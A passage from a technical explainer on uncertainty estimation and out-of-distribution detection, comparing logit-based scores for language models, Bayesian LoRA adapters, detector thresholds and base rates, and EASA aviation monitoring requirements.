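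Their method, LogTokU, takes the $K$ largest logits $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_K$ as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over lists of probabilities that becomes narrower as its parameters grow. With $\alpha_0$ as their sum, the two uncertainties are

$$\mathrm{AU} = \psi(1+\alpha_0) - \frac{1}{\alpha_0}\sum_{k} \alpha_k\,\psi(1+\alpha_k), \qquad \mathrm{EU} = \frac{K}{K+\alpha_0},$$

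where $\psi$ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. The aleatoric term AU is high when the top logits are similar, and the epistemic term EU is high when they are low. A token's reliability is $1/(\mathrm{AU}\times\mathrm{EU})$, and an answer's reliability is the average over its least reliable tokens. A comma that several other words could have replaced has a high AU but a low EU, so it needn't make the answer look unreliable. The method requires no repeated sampling.

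Ma and colleagues tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, and used an automatic text-similarity measure to decide which answers were correct. The table gives the AUROC.

| Model | Token probability | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | LogTokU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2 7B | 61.4% | 64.3% | 49.2% | 71.8% |
| LLaMA2 13B | 68.4% | 72.5% | 53.7% | 79.8% |
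| LLaMA2 70B | 66.4% | 69.1% | 49.5% | 71.8% |
| LLaMA3 3B | 66.7% | 68.6% | 57.3% | 71.0% |
| LLaMA3 8B | 64.8% | 66.5% | 54.0% | 73.6% |
| LLaMA3 70B | 61.2% | 64.0% | 62.9% | 69.7% |

LogTokU beat token entropy by 2.4 to 7.5 points. It also beat the best alternative by 1.6 to 11.4 points in a test where models labelled the emotions in tweets and used the score to decide whether to risk a second label.

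### Two prompts with the same probability

These results are encouraging, but the theory behind them has a problem, because the softmax ignores a shift common to all the logits. Suppose the top two logits are 20 and 18 after one prompt and 30 and 28 after another. The 50,000 other tokens in the vocabulary have logits near 0 after the first prompt and near 13 after the second, too low to noticeably affect the probabilities. The top token then has a probability of 88% in both cases.

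Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026), in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, show how to remove the common level without changing what the model does. Each token has an output vector, and its logit is the product of that vector with the final hidden state $h$. The mean logit is therefore $\mu \cdot h$, where $\mu$ is the average output vector. Subtracting $\mu$ from every output vector sets the mean logit to zero for every prompt and leaves all the probabilities, the loss and the gradients unchanged. Applying LogTokU with $K=2$ before and after this subtraction gives:

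| | Top two logits | Top probability | AU | EU | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, before and after | 20, 18 | 88% | 0.68 | 0.050 | 29 |
| Prompt 2, before | 30, 28 | 88% | 0.68 | 0.033 | 44 |
| Prompt 2, after | 17, 15 | 88% | 0.68 | 0.059 | 25 |

Prompt 2 looks more reliable before the subtraction and less reliable after it, although both versions of the model assign the same probability to every possible text. So the higher logits don't show that the model saw more training text like prompt 2. (The AU values are also close to 0.69, the maximum for two tokens, because the formula compares 20 with 18 instead of their exponentials.)

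The model favours the top token over the runner-up by about 7 to 1 after both prompts. In a fixed model, the logit level might still correlate with correctness, since it depends on the hidden state and therefore on the prompt, but only a test on labelled answers can establish whether it does. The logit values of 20 and 30 also do not measure how far the logit would move under other plausible weights.

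Ma and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They rewrite the cross-entropy loss as a loss from evidential learning plus a term that constrains the logits, and conclude that training does control the overall level of the logits. But adding a constant to every logit changes the two parts by equal and opposite amounts, so their sum, the ordinary cross-entropy, does not constrain that level. For this reason, *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly* (2026) removes the common shift before measuring how logits change during a model's reasoning.

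Comparing levels across models is even less safe, because developers control the level in different ways. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the training loss for OLMo 2 includes an extra term, $10^{-4}\ln^2 Z$, where $Z$ is the denominator of the softmax. This term pushes the energy, $\ln Z$, towards zero. If the energy reached zero for every prompt, each logit would equal its token's log probability, so the logits would add no information beyond the probabilities. Gemma 2 instead squeezes every logit into the range from −30 to 30, as Stollenwerk and colleagues describe.

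### Semantic Energy

Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, combine raw logits with the grouping step from semantic entropy. For a group $C$ of answers with the same meaning, out of $n$ sampled answers, the uncertainty is

$$U(C) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x \in C}\frac{1}{T_x}\sum_{t=1}^{T_x} z(x_t),$$

where $T_x$ is the number of tokens in answer $x$ and $z(x_t)$ is the logit of its $t$-th token. Suppose the average logit is 20. The uncertainty is −20 if all five sampled answers agree and −12 for a group of three, so the score responds to both agreement and logit level.

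Ma and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B and ERNIE-21B-A3B on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and on a Chinese counterpart. The last two columns cover only questions where all the sampled answers agreed.

| Model | Questions | Semantic entropy, AUROC | Semantic Energy, AUROC | Semantic Energy when all agree, AUROC | Wrong when all agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Chinese | 71.6% | 76.1% | 66.7% | 44% |
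| Qwen3-8B | TriviaQA | 69.6% | 74.8% | 62.1% | 25% |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B | Chinese | 77.4% | 80.2% | 58.9% | 23% |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B | TriviaQA | 75.1% | 81.0% | 65.8% | 14% |

Agreement among a model's answers is a poor guarantee of correctness. On questions where all the answers agree, semantic entropy is always zero, so its AUROC is 50% and any score with some information about correctness would beat it. Ma and colleagues compared their method only with semantic entropy, so the gains could come from using token-level information at all, rather than from using raw logits specifically. The average log probability of the same answers would have been a useful control.

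They also concede that logits are not strictly energies, because the cross-entropy loss only partly determines them. They attribute the logits' energy-like behaviour to the network's initialisation and to regularisation during training.

### Raw logits on other models

Later comparisons are much less favourable. In *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, Srey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested ten uncertainty scores on five models and three sets of questions, including SciQ, which covers science, and PopQA, which covers obscure people and things. Each cell gives the AUROC for token entropy, then for energy.

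| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | 73.5%, 45.9% | 69.0%, 50.3% | 33.9%, 55.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 84.6%, 78.9% | 76.3%, 74.1% | 65.4%, 69.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.9%, 70.5% | 82.3%, 67.5% | 77.4%, 77.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 83.3%, 80.5% | 77.1%, 76.2% | 87.1%, 87.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72.8%, 67.1% | 74.0%, 54.8% | 79.1%, 39.4% |

Energy beat entropy in only three of the 15 comparisons, all on PopQA. For Gemma-2-9B on PopQA, energy was worse than guessing, so its scores tended to indicate more certainty for wrong answers than for right ones.

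Entropy is also unreliable, scoring 33.9% for Qwen-3-4B. Srey and colleagues describe how it can fail. Suppose a model is equally likely to choose a right or a wrong answer at one token, then generates the rest of either answer with no uncertainty. The entropy is the same at every step of both answers, so it can't distinguish them. They also prove that a score with little information about correctness must have an AUROC near 50%. Recalibrating that score alone can't add the missing information.

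Rajwal, Das and Ghosal (2026), in *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?*, compared raw and normalised scores more directly. For each of 1,323 scientific papers, they gave a model the background and research question and scored 16 candidate hypotheses, one of which was the paper's own. One method picked the candidate with the highest average token log probability, and the other picked the candidate with the highest average raw logit. Random choice would pick the paper's own hypothesis 6% of the time.

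| Model | Right with log probability | Right with raw logit |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32.2% | 53.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.8% | 45.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 32.7% | 41.1% |
| GPT OSS 20B | 27.8% | 24.9% |
| Phi-4 | 32.7% | 24.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 34.6% | 26.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 35.2% | 13.5% |

The averages over the seven models are almost equal, at 33.1% and 32.8%, but the models agree far less when scored by raw logits. All seven picked the right hypothesis for 167 papers with log probabilities and for only 3 with raw logits. This is roughly what we would expect if logit levels varied in ways specific to each model. Rajwal and colleagues suspect that the squeezing of logits explains the poor result for Gemma 2. Squeezing can't explain all the losses, since Gemma 4 doesn't use the same squeezing and still lost 8 points. The Llama 3.2 1B result is also hard to interpret. Experts wrote the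 real hypotheses, so a high score may partly reflect fluent writing.

### Uncertainty in a small adapter

Sensitivity to the weights avoids the problem of the logit level because it measures how predictions change, not how high the logits are. The difficulty is that the full covariance matrix for a model with 7 billion weights would have about $5\times10^{19}$ entries.

Researchers usually restrict the sensitivity calculation to the weights that fine-tuning adds. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each chosen weight matrix $W_0$ and adds the product of two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, so the layer uses $W_0 + BA$. If $W_0$ is 4,096 by 4,096 and the adapter has rank 8, $B$ and $A$ together contain 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in $W_0$.

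In *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023) fit a Laplace approximation to these adapters after ordinary fine-tuning. For LLaMA2-7B, rank-8 adapters have about 6 million weights. That is still too many for a full covariance matrix, so they approximate the curvature in blocks, using one matrix for a layer's inputs and another for the gradients at its outputs. The covariance of the logits is $J\Sigma J^{\top}$, as before, but $J$ contains only derivatives with respect to the adapter weights.

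Yang and colleagues get probabilities by drawing logits from the resulting Gaussian and averaging the softmax outputs. This worked considerably better than the probit correction, possibly because the correction ignores covariances between logits. The method, called Laplace-LoRA, needs no separate validation data, but *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that it requires backpropagation through the model at test time.

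The tests used multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, and the calculation used only the logits of the permitted answers, such as A, B, C and D. This turns the language model into an ordinary classifier with a few classes. It avoids the problems of length and wording, but the results provide little evidence about free-form answers.

### What the frozen weights leave out

For training data $D$ and adapter weights $\Delta$, the averaged prediction is

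$$P(y \mid x, D) = \int P(y \mid x, W_0, \Delta)\,P(\Delta \mid D)\,d\Delta.$$

The base weights $W_0$ are fixed, so uncertainty about the adapter leaves out uncertainty about the base model. In the two-weight example, suppose fine-tuning adjusts only the first weight and the second belongs to the frozen base. The logit variance of input B at (0, 4) then falls from 64 to 0, and its confidence returns to the uncorrected 98.2%.

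A real adapter can change the model's behaviour in many directions, so the variance won't usually vanish like this. But the variance measures only how firmly the fine-tuning data determine the adapter, not how firmly the pretraining text determined the rest of the model. If the base model has learned a false claim that no fine-tuning example touches, the plausible adapters may all preserve it, and the variance will be low even though the answer is wrong. Conversely, the variance may be high for a question the base model answers well, because the question is unlike the fine-tuning examples.

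Yang and colleagues chose fine-tuning partly because its datasets are small and fine-tuned models tend to be poorly calibrated, while large pretrained models are already reasonably well calibrated. *Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies a similar curvature approximation at a fixed checkpoint, without fine-tuning adapters.

### Bayesian adapters on new subjects

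On data like the fine-tuning set, temperature scaling, a much simpler method, is often about as good as recent Bayesian adapters (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026, *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*). Part of the reason is that fine-tuning adds little on many of the usual benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, it raised accuracy only from 91.2% to 91.8%. On Winogrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, the performance of all the methods converged as the training set grew.

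Fine-tuning can make a model's confidence less reliable while barely improving its accuracy. Samplawski and colleagues report that ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems paired with diagrams, from 50.2% to 51.3%. But it also raised the average negative log probability of the right answer from 1.7 to 4.8, so the model had become far more confident in some of its wrong answers.

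Papers on several newer methods report large improvements in calibration. In *Bayesian-LoRA*, Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026) learn the distribution over the adapter during fine-tuning, which reduces the calibration error by up to 84%. Their method adds about 0.42 million parameters and takes 1.2 times the training resources of ordinary LoRA.

But a Bayesian adapter can still be badly overconfident on a new subject. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) gives these results for C-LoRA, one of the methods it compares, on Llama3.1-8B fine-tuned on the science questions of OpenBookQA:

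| Test questions | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 86.9% | 6.5% |
| ARC-Easy | 85.5% | 5.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | 81.6% | 7.1% |
| Chemistry | 45.6% | 26.5% |
| Physics | 40.4% | 30.3% |

If the calibration error on physics came entirely from overconfidence, the average confidence there was about 71%, while accuracy was 40%. Averaging over adapters evidently left the confidence far too high.

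*Calibrated Adaptation* (2026) reports a similar pattern for Laplace-LoRA on LLaMA-2-7B. The Bayesian methods differed only modestly on familiar data, but when the subject changed, both ordinary LoRA and Laplace-LoRA became overconfident. The paper's method, which uses a different prior for the adapter matrices, stayed better calibrated. Temperature scaling was competitive when the new subject was known in advance, but had to be refitted for each subject.

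### What users of closed models can measure

All the methods described so far need access that many users don't have. Someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model has the logits, the gradients and the fine-tuning data, but the provider of a closed model may return log probabilities for a few tokens, or only the text.

Log probabilities give the differences between logits but not their absolute values, so they aren't enough to compute LogTokU or Semantic Energy. Laplace-LoRA also needs gradients, so a user can't apply it to a closed model.

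Rajwal and colleagues ran into this limit with GPT-5, whose token logits were not available, so they had to ask it to rank the hypotheses in words. It put the right one first for 16.6% of the papers, but they tried only one prompt, and a better one might have raised that figure. *VLM-UQBench* (2026), which tests models that take both images and text, could apply only four of nine scores to the Gemini models, the four based on sampled answers. *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (2026) addresses the most restricted case, in which the model returns only its final response.

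A user who sees only the model's text can still ask the same question several times, group the answers by meaning and count them. In Ma and colleagues' LogTokU tests on TruthfulQA, a version of semantic entropy that uses counts instead of probabilities came within 0.6 points of the original on every model, though neither did well. Because repeated answers from one model all come from the same weights, their disagreement reflects the randomness in how the model picks tokens and can't show how the answer would change under other plausible weights.

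## Testing a detector and deciding what to do with flagged inputs

Before choosing a score, a user has to decide what it should detect. An input can be unfamiliar, the network's answer can be wrong, or the answer can be unstable, meaning that other plausible weights would change it. One of these problems often occurs without the others. Input B at (0, 4) is unfamiliar and its class is unstable, but the class may still be right. A photograph that 70% of annotators call a cat can be familiar and have a stable prediction, yet "cat" will disagree with the label 30% of the time. A network trained on photographs may also classify a drawing of a cat correctly.

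### How the best measure depends on the task

Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, show that the best measure for one of these tasks can be the worst for another. They start with several predictions for each input, for example from an ensemble, and derive uncertainty measures from a loss function. Total uncertainty is the expected loss of the averaged prediction. Epistemic uncertainty is the part of that loss that would disappear if we knew the true class probabilities.

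With the log loss, total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged probabilities and epistemic uncertainty is the mutual information. The zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Its total uncertainty is one minus the largest averaged probability, and its epistemic uncertainty is above 0 only when the networks disagree about the top class. Suppose one network gives "cat" 90% and another gives it 60%. Both choose "cat", so the zero-one epistemic uncertainty is 0. The mutual information is 0.06 because their probabilities differ.

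| Measure | Detecting OOD images, AUROC (higher is better) | Abstaining, average error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 86.0% | 27.6% |
| Zero-one epistemic uncertainty | 76.2% | 23.3% |
| Entropy of the averaged probabilities | not tested | 23.4% |
| One minus the top averaged probability | not tested | 20.4% |

The first column is for an ensemble of five networks trained on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data. The second is for a random forest, a collection of decision trees, that predicts the type of forest cover on a piece of land. Hofman and colleagues rejected increasing shares of the random forest's predictions, from none to all, starting with the most uncertain, and averaged the error on the remaining predictions across those shares. Mutual information scored best in the first test and worst in the second. But the first test compared only epistemic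 measures, so it doesn't show whether mutual information would have scored better than plain confidence.

The abstention result arises because the prediction with the lowest uncertainty is kept at almost every rejection rate, so its error counts most in the average. With three predictions, the weights are proportional to 1.83, 0.83 and 0.33. The average is therefore lowest when the predictions are ranked by expected loss, which total uncertainty estimates when it is based on the same loss. In practice, the two losses need not match exactly. When Hofman and colleagues scored the forest by log loss, a measure based on squared error did about as well as entropy (0.915 against 0.916).

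They also tested a third use, choosing which inputs to label next. Selecting inputs by zero-one epistemic uncertainty gave the best accuracy for a given number of labels on the image datasets they tried. A new label is most useful where plausible networks predict different classes, and less useful where they differ only in confidence.

### Choosing a score

The other constraint is what the user has access to and can afford.

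| What the user has | Possible score | Cost | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A language model's answers only | Disagreement among repeated answers | Several queries per input | Mistakes that the model repeats |
| Logits | Top probability, maximum logit or energy | Almost none | Gives A and B the same score |
| Features and training data | Mahalanobis distance | One pass over the training data | Unfamiliar inputs with familiar features |
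| Weights and training data | Logit variance or SCOD | One pass over the training data, then gradients for each input | Errors that all plausible weights share |
| Budget to train several networks | Ensemble disagreement | Several times the training and prediction time | Shortcuts that every network learns |

To detect wrong answers, one minus the highest averaged probability is a sensible starting score. To detect unstable answers, the gap between the top two logits divided by the gap's standard deviation is more direct. Detecting unfamiliar inputs requires a distance or a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Softmax confidence is a good baseline because it needs no extra computation, and a score that needs more is worth keeping only if it beats that baseline on the user's own tests.

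### Setting the threshold

Setting the detector's threshold requires only familiar inputs. If 1,000 held-out familiar inputs are sorted by unfamiliarity score, from lowest to highest, a threshold at the 950th score accepts 95% of them. The inputs have to be held out because a network usually fits its training examples more closely than new ones, so a threshold set on training examples would tend to flag more than 5% of new familiar inputs.

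Even with held-out inputs, the 5% is an estimate. For 1,000 independent inputs, the standard error is about 0.7 percentage points, so the true rate of false flags could easily be anywhere from 3.6% to 6.4%. The error is larger if the inputs are a thousand frames from one video, which contain much less information than a thousand separate photographs. The threshold also needs resetting whenever the network or the camera changes.

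How useful the flags are depends heavily on how common OOD inputs are. Suppose 10,000 inputs arrive, 1% of them are OOD, the threshold accepts 95% of familiar inputs, and FPR95 is 20%. The detector flags 5% of the 9,900 familiar inputs, which is 495, and 80% of the 100 OOD inputs, which is 80. Only 80 of the 575 flags, or 14%, are right, and 20 OOD inputs pass. The same detector looks very different at other base rates:

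| Share of OOD inputs | Familiar inputs flagged | OOD inputs flagged | Flags that are right | OOD inputs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 500 | 8 | 1.6% | 2 |
| 1% | 495 | 80 | 14% | 20 |
| 10% | 450 | 800 | 64% | 200 |

AUROC and FPR95 are the same in every row, so a user can't work out from either one how many flags will be false alarms. Benchmarks often contain similar numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images, which makes flags look far more trustworthy than they would be in most deployments.

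### Testing on shifts not used for tuning

Many detectors have settings, such as FOLD's normalisation strength or the number of layers in SCOD, whose best values differ between sets of unfamiliar images. A user who tunes a setting on one set should therefore test the detector on others. These should include far-OOD inputs as well as near-OOD inputs that could plausibly turn up in use. For example, if the unfamiliar inputs will mostly be fish species that the classifier wasn't trained to recognise, testing on photographs of house numbers gives little indication of how well the detector will work.

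It's better to report results on each test set separately than to average them. A detector that scores 99% on three easy sets and 55% on a hard one averages 88%, which isn't close to its score on any of them. Small test sets also give imprecise results. With 100 OOD images, a measured FPR95 of 20% has a standard error of 4 points.

The test should also measure the failure the user wants to catch. If that failure is a wrong answer, the inputs need labels, and accepting a correctly classified drawing should not count as a detector error. If the failure is an unstable answer, a few networks trained from different random starts can serve as a rough reference, although they may share errors.

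### Responding to a flag

A flag is only useful if it leads to some action. The system can abstain, pass the input to a person, switch to a safe fallback such as a slower conventional method, or store the input for labelling. Abstaining does little harm when someone can easily take another photograph, but a system landing an aircraft can't just stop, so its fallback has to be ready beforehand.

Whether a detector is worth using depends on how bad a miss is and how much work it takes to handle a flag. In the 1% example, the detector reduces the number of OOD inputs that get through from 100 to 20, but someone has to handle 575 flags. If handling a flag always resolves the problem, the detector is worth using when a miss is more than 575/80, or about 7, times as bad as having to handle a flag.

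The same calculation can be used to choose the threshold. A looser threshold that accepts 99% of familiar inputs but also accepts half of the OOD inputs would produce 149 flags and 50 misses. The original threshold catches 30 more OOD inputs but raises 426 more flags, so it is better only if a miss is more than about 14 times as bad as a flag.

When 86% of flags are false alarms, human reviewers may start accepting flagged inputs without checking them properly, and so miss real errors. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) cautions that putting a human "in the loop" isn't enough, and lists training, alerting, override and recovery as parts of a workable human role.

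Reviewers should also look at some accepted inputs, because labels for flagged inputs alone can't show how many OOD inputs the detector missed. In the example, the 20 missed OOD inputs are among 9,425 accepted ones, so a random sample of 500 would contain about one. That is too few to estimate the miss rate precisely, but the sample could reveal a miss rate much higher than the one estimated in testing.

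### Whether detectors answer the wrong question

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that refining these scores will not make them reliable OOD detectors. A classifier learns only the features that help to separate its own classes. A network trained on cats and dogs need not learn the features that distinguish both from an aeroplane, and may confidently classify an aeroplane as a dog. Feature distance measures whether an input has unusual features, and confidence measures how strongly the network favours one known class over the others, so neither measures whether the input came from a different source.

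In the simplest test, a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks classified 95% of images from those classes correctly. But the Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUROC of only 53.7%, because the features of dogs and cats overlapped almost entirely.

To find out how much of the problem lies in the features, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on features from both familiar and unfamiliar images. A real detector can't train on the unfamiliar images it will face, so the classifier's performance estimates the best that any feature-based detector could do. Even this classifier couldn't fully separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD, a hard set of images from other classes. With features from the largest model they tried, a vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data, its AUROC was still more than 5 points below perfect.

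Actual detectors did worse because they also used irrelevant features. Restricting the Mahalanobis distance to the most useful directions raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But finding those directions required access to the unfamiliar images, and the directions that worked best for one set of these images made detection worse on others.

Logit scores distinguish poorly between unfamiliar images and ambiguous ones. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label could fit and a network's low confidence is appropriate. Logit scores separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%. Across 14 ImageNet networks, the average FPR95 of logit scores was over 60%. With an FPR95 of 60% in the base-rate example, only 40 of the 535 flagged inputs would be OOD, and another 60 OOD inputs would pass.

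The usual remedies have problems of their own:

- Adding an "anything else" class works only if its training examples resemble what arrives later. A network that learned to tell keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class, put bottles and cans in that class but failed on hamsters and mice.
- Training a network to be unsure about a collection of unfamiliar images improved detection on most benchmarks. It also lowered accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of familiar classes, which the network should have been able to classify.
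- Modelling the familiar data alone isn't enough. If familiar values are normally distributed around 0 and unfamiliar ones around 2, then −3 and 3 are equally improbable as familiar values, but only 3 is likely to be unfamiliar.

The objection most relevant to parameter sensitivity is that epistemic uncertainty disappears as familiar data accumulate and the plausible weights narrow towards a single setting, even though OOD inputs still exist. Li and colleagues illustrated this with a last-layer Laplace approximation on three classes. As the training set grew, detection got worse and approached the performance of the network without the approximation.

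The two-weight example shows the same effect. Suppose the training set becomes 100 times as large, with the same mix of inputs and the same trained weights. The data's contribution to the curvature for the second weight then rises from 0.05 to 5, so B's logit variance falls from 64 to about 3.1. B's averaged probability rises from 0.686 to 0.937, although B is just as unusual as before.

I think the best reply is available in that example too.

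B's prediction is better supported than it was, because the data now constrain the second weight much more tightly. Its sensitivity score should fall if the score is meant to show whether another plausible network would disagree, even though the lower score is misleading about whether the input comes from another source. Li and colleagues' argument therefore counts against using sensitivity as a general OOD detector, but much less against using it to find unstable predictions.

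The ranking can also hold when the averaged probability stops being informative. B's logit variance was 400 times A's before the extra data and is about 1,900 times A's afterwards. More data of the same kind would not reduce the uncertainty about the weight of a feature that is always zero in training.

Some of the accepted inputs in Li and colleagues' tests may also be harmless. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another accepted over 95% of examples from SNLI, a different dataset. SNLI uses the same three labels, so many of the model's answers could be right. Li and colleagues say that users often need a network to cope with mild shifts rather than flag them. They also say that pretraining on many classes generally improves detection. Hofman and colleagues cite Li and colleagues' criticism and accept that how well mutual information works may depend on the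 kind of shift.

A detector based on parameter sensitivity can miss a dog if the classifier has learned nothing that distinguishes dogs from cats. The classifier can give the dog a wrong label with high confidence, and that label can stay the same when the parameters change slightly. A user who needs to catch such cases needs information from outside the classifier.

### Inputs that a search has selected

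All these error rates apply to inputs chosen without regard to the network's output. They can be far too low when inputs are chosen because the network rates them highly, as when an attacker alters an image or a program searches for the molecule with the best predicted properties.

One reason is that a search tends to select overestimates. Suppose a program picks the highest logit among 1,010 candidates whose correct logits are all 4. A thousand of them resemble A and ten resemble B. Their errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.4 for the thousand and 8 for the ten. The largest error will be about 1.3 among the thousand and about 12 among the ten, so the program picks one of the ten more than 99% of the time, although they make up only 1% of the pool.

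A detector that rejects inputs with high logit variance would help here, but a search can also find inputs that the detector wrongly accepts. If each OOD candidate has an independent 20% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten passes is 89%. An attacker who can compute the detector's gradients can adjust the input to lower the score directly.

Scores that depend on confidence are especially easy to fool, because raising the network's output also makes the input look more familiar. For example, a search that moves B outwards to raise its logit also lowers B's Fisher-based score until the detector accepts B, whereas a detector that used the logit variance would keep flagging it.

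Hofman and colleagues' results include a mild test of how a detector handles selected inputs. ImageNet-O contains objects outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and its creators kept images that a ResNet-50 had confidently assigned to one of those classes. The table gives the AUROC of mutual information for a different network trained on ImageNet.

| Unfamiliar images | Dropout | Laplace approximation |
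|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-O | 71.1% | 78.9% |
| Scenes | 80.9% | 81.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 87.6% | 93.5% |
| House numbers | 96.9% | 99.4% |

Both methods did worst on the selected images in ImageNet-O. Selection is probably only part of the reason, since these images also resemble ImageNet more closely than house numbers do. The test is mild because the images are natural and were selected for another network's confidence on them, not for their ability to evade the detector. Inputs found by searching for ways to evade the detector would be harder to catch, so anyone who expects such a search should run one as part of the test.

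### Monitoring requirements in aviation

Aviation regulators want a system to detect when it leaves the conditions it was designed for, which EASA calls the operational design domain in a concept paper from March 2024. One objective is for applicants to design a system that can monitor whether its inputs lie inside this domain, "both in terms of input parameter range and distribution". Other objectives call for an indication of confidence in the output, and for monitoring whether this confidence and the system's performance stay within specified limits. The monitoring results must also be recorded.

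These objectives are not yet binding, and the paper's foreword says that it isn't definitive guidance. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications, which it presents as a response to the EU's AI Act. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March 2026, that EASA's responses were still pending on 10 September, and that a second proposal will apply the framework to individual areas of aviation. A draft of the next concept paper, which EASA (2026) opened for comment until August, extends the guidance to operations in which the human user may be absent, so it would not always be possible to ask a person about a flagged input.

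Many boundaries of the operational design domain (ODD) are explicit. Torens and Gupta (2025), of the German Aerospace Center, give the example of a system approved for daytime use between 10 am and 2 pm. That limit can be checked with a clock but not with a sensitivity score, because an image taken at 3 pm is outside the domain but may look ordinary and get a low score. A score computed during operation also can't replace the evidence needed beforehand. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems*, describe EASA's guidelines as requiring applicants to demonstrate complete coverage of the domain, with no critical gaps.

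A sensitivity score could help with the distribution part of the objective by flagging a new combination of values that are each within range. It fits the confidence objectives more naturally, because it measures how well the data support an output. SCOD separated large errors from small ones in the test on simulated runway images, which is encouraging for that use. But a low score wouldn't guarantee performance, since all the plausible weights can produce the same error.

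The scores may be more useful together than individually. EASA gives drift in a system's inputs as an example of what designers should evaluate from recorded data. In the base-rate example, 10,000 familiar inputs would produce about 500 flags, with a standard deviation of 22 if the inputs are independent. If 1% of the inputs were OOD, the expected number would be 575, more than three standard deviations higher. The total could therefore reveal a shift even though only 14% of the individual flags are right. But detecting the shift this way requires knowing the normal flag rate precisely. If the threshold came from only 1,000 held-out inputs, the uncertainty in that rate alone would be about 70 flags, nearly as many as the extra 75.
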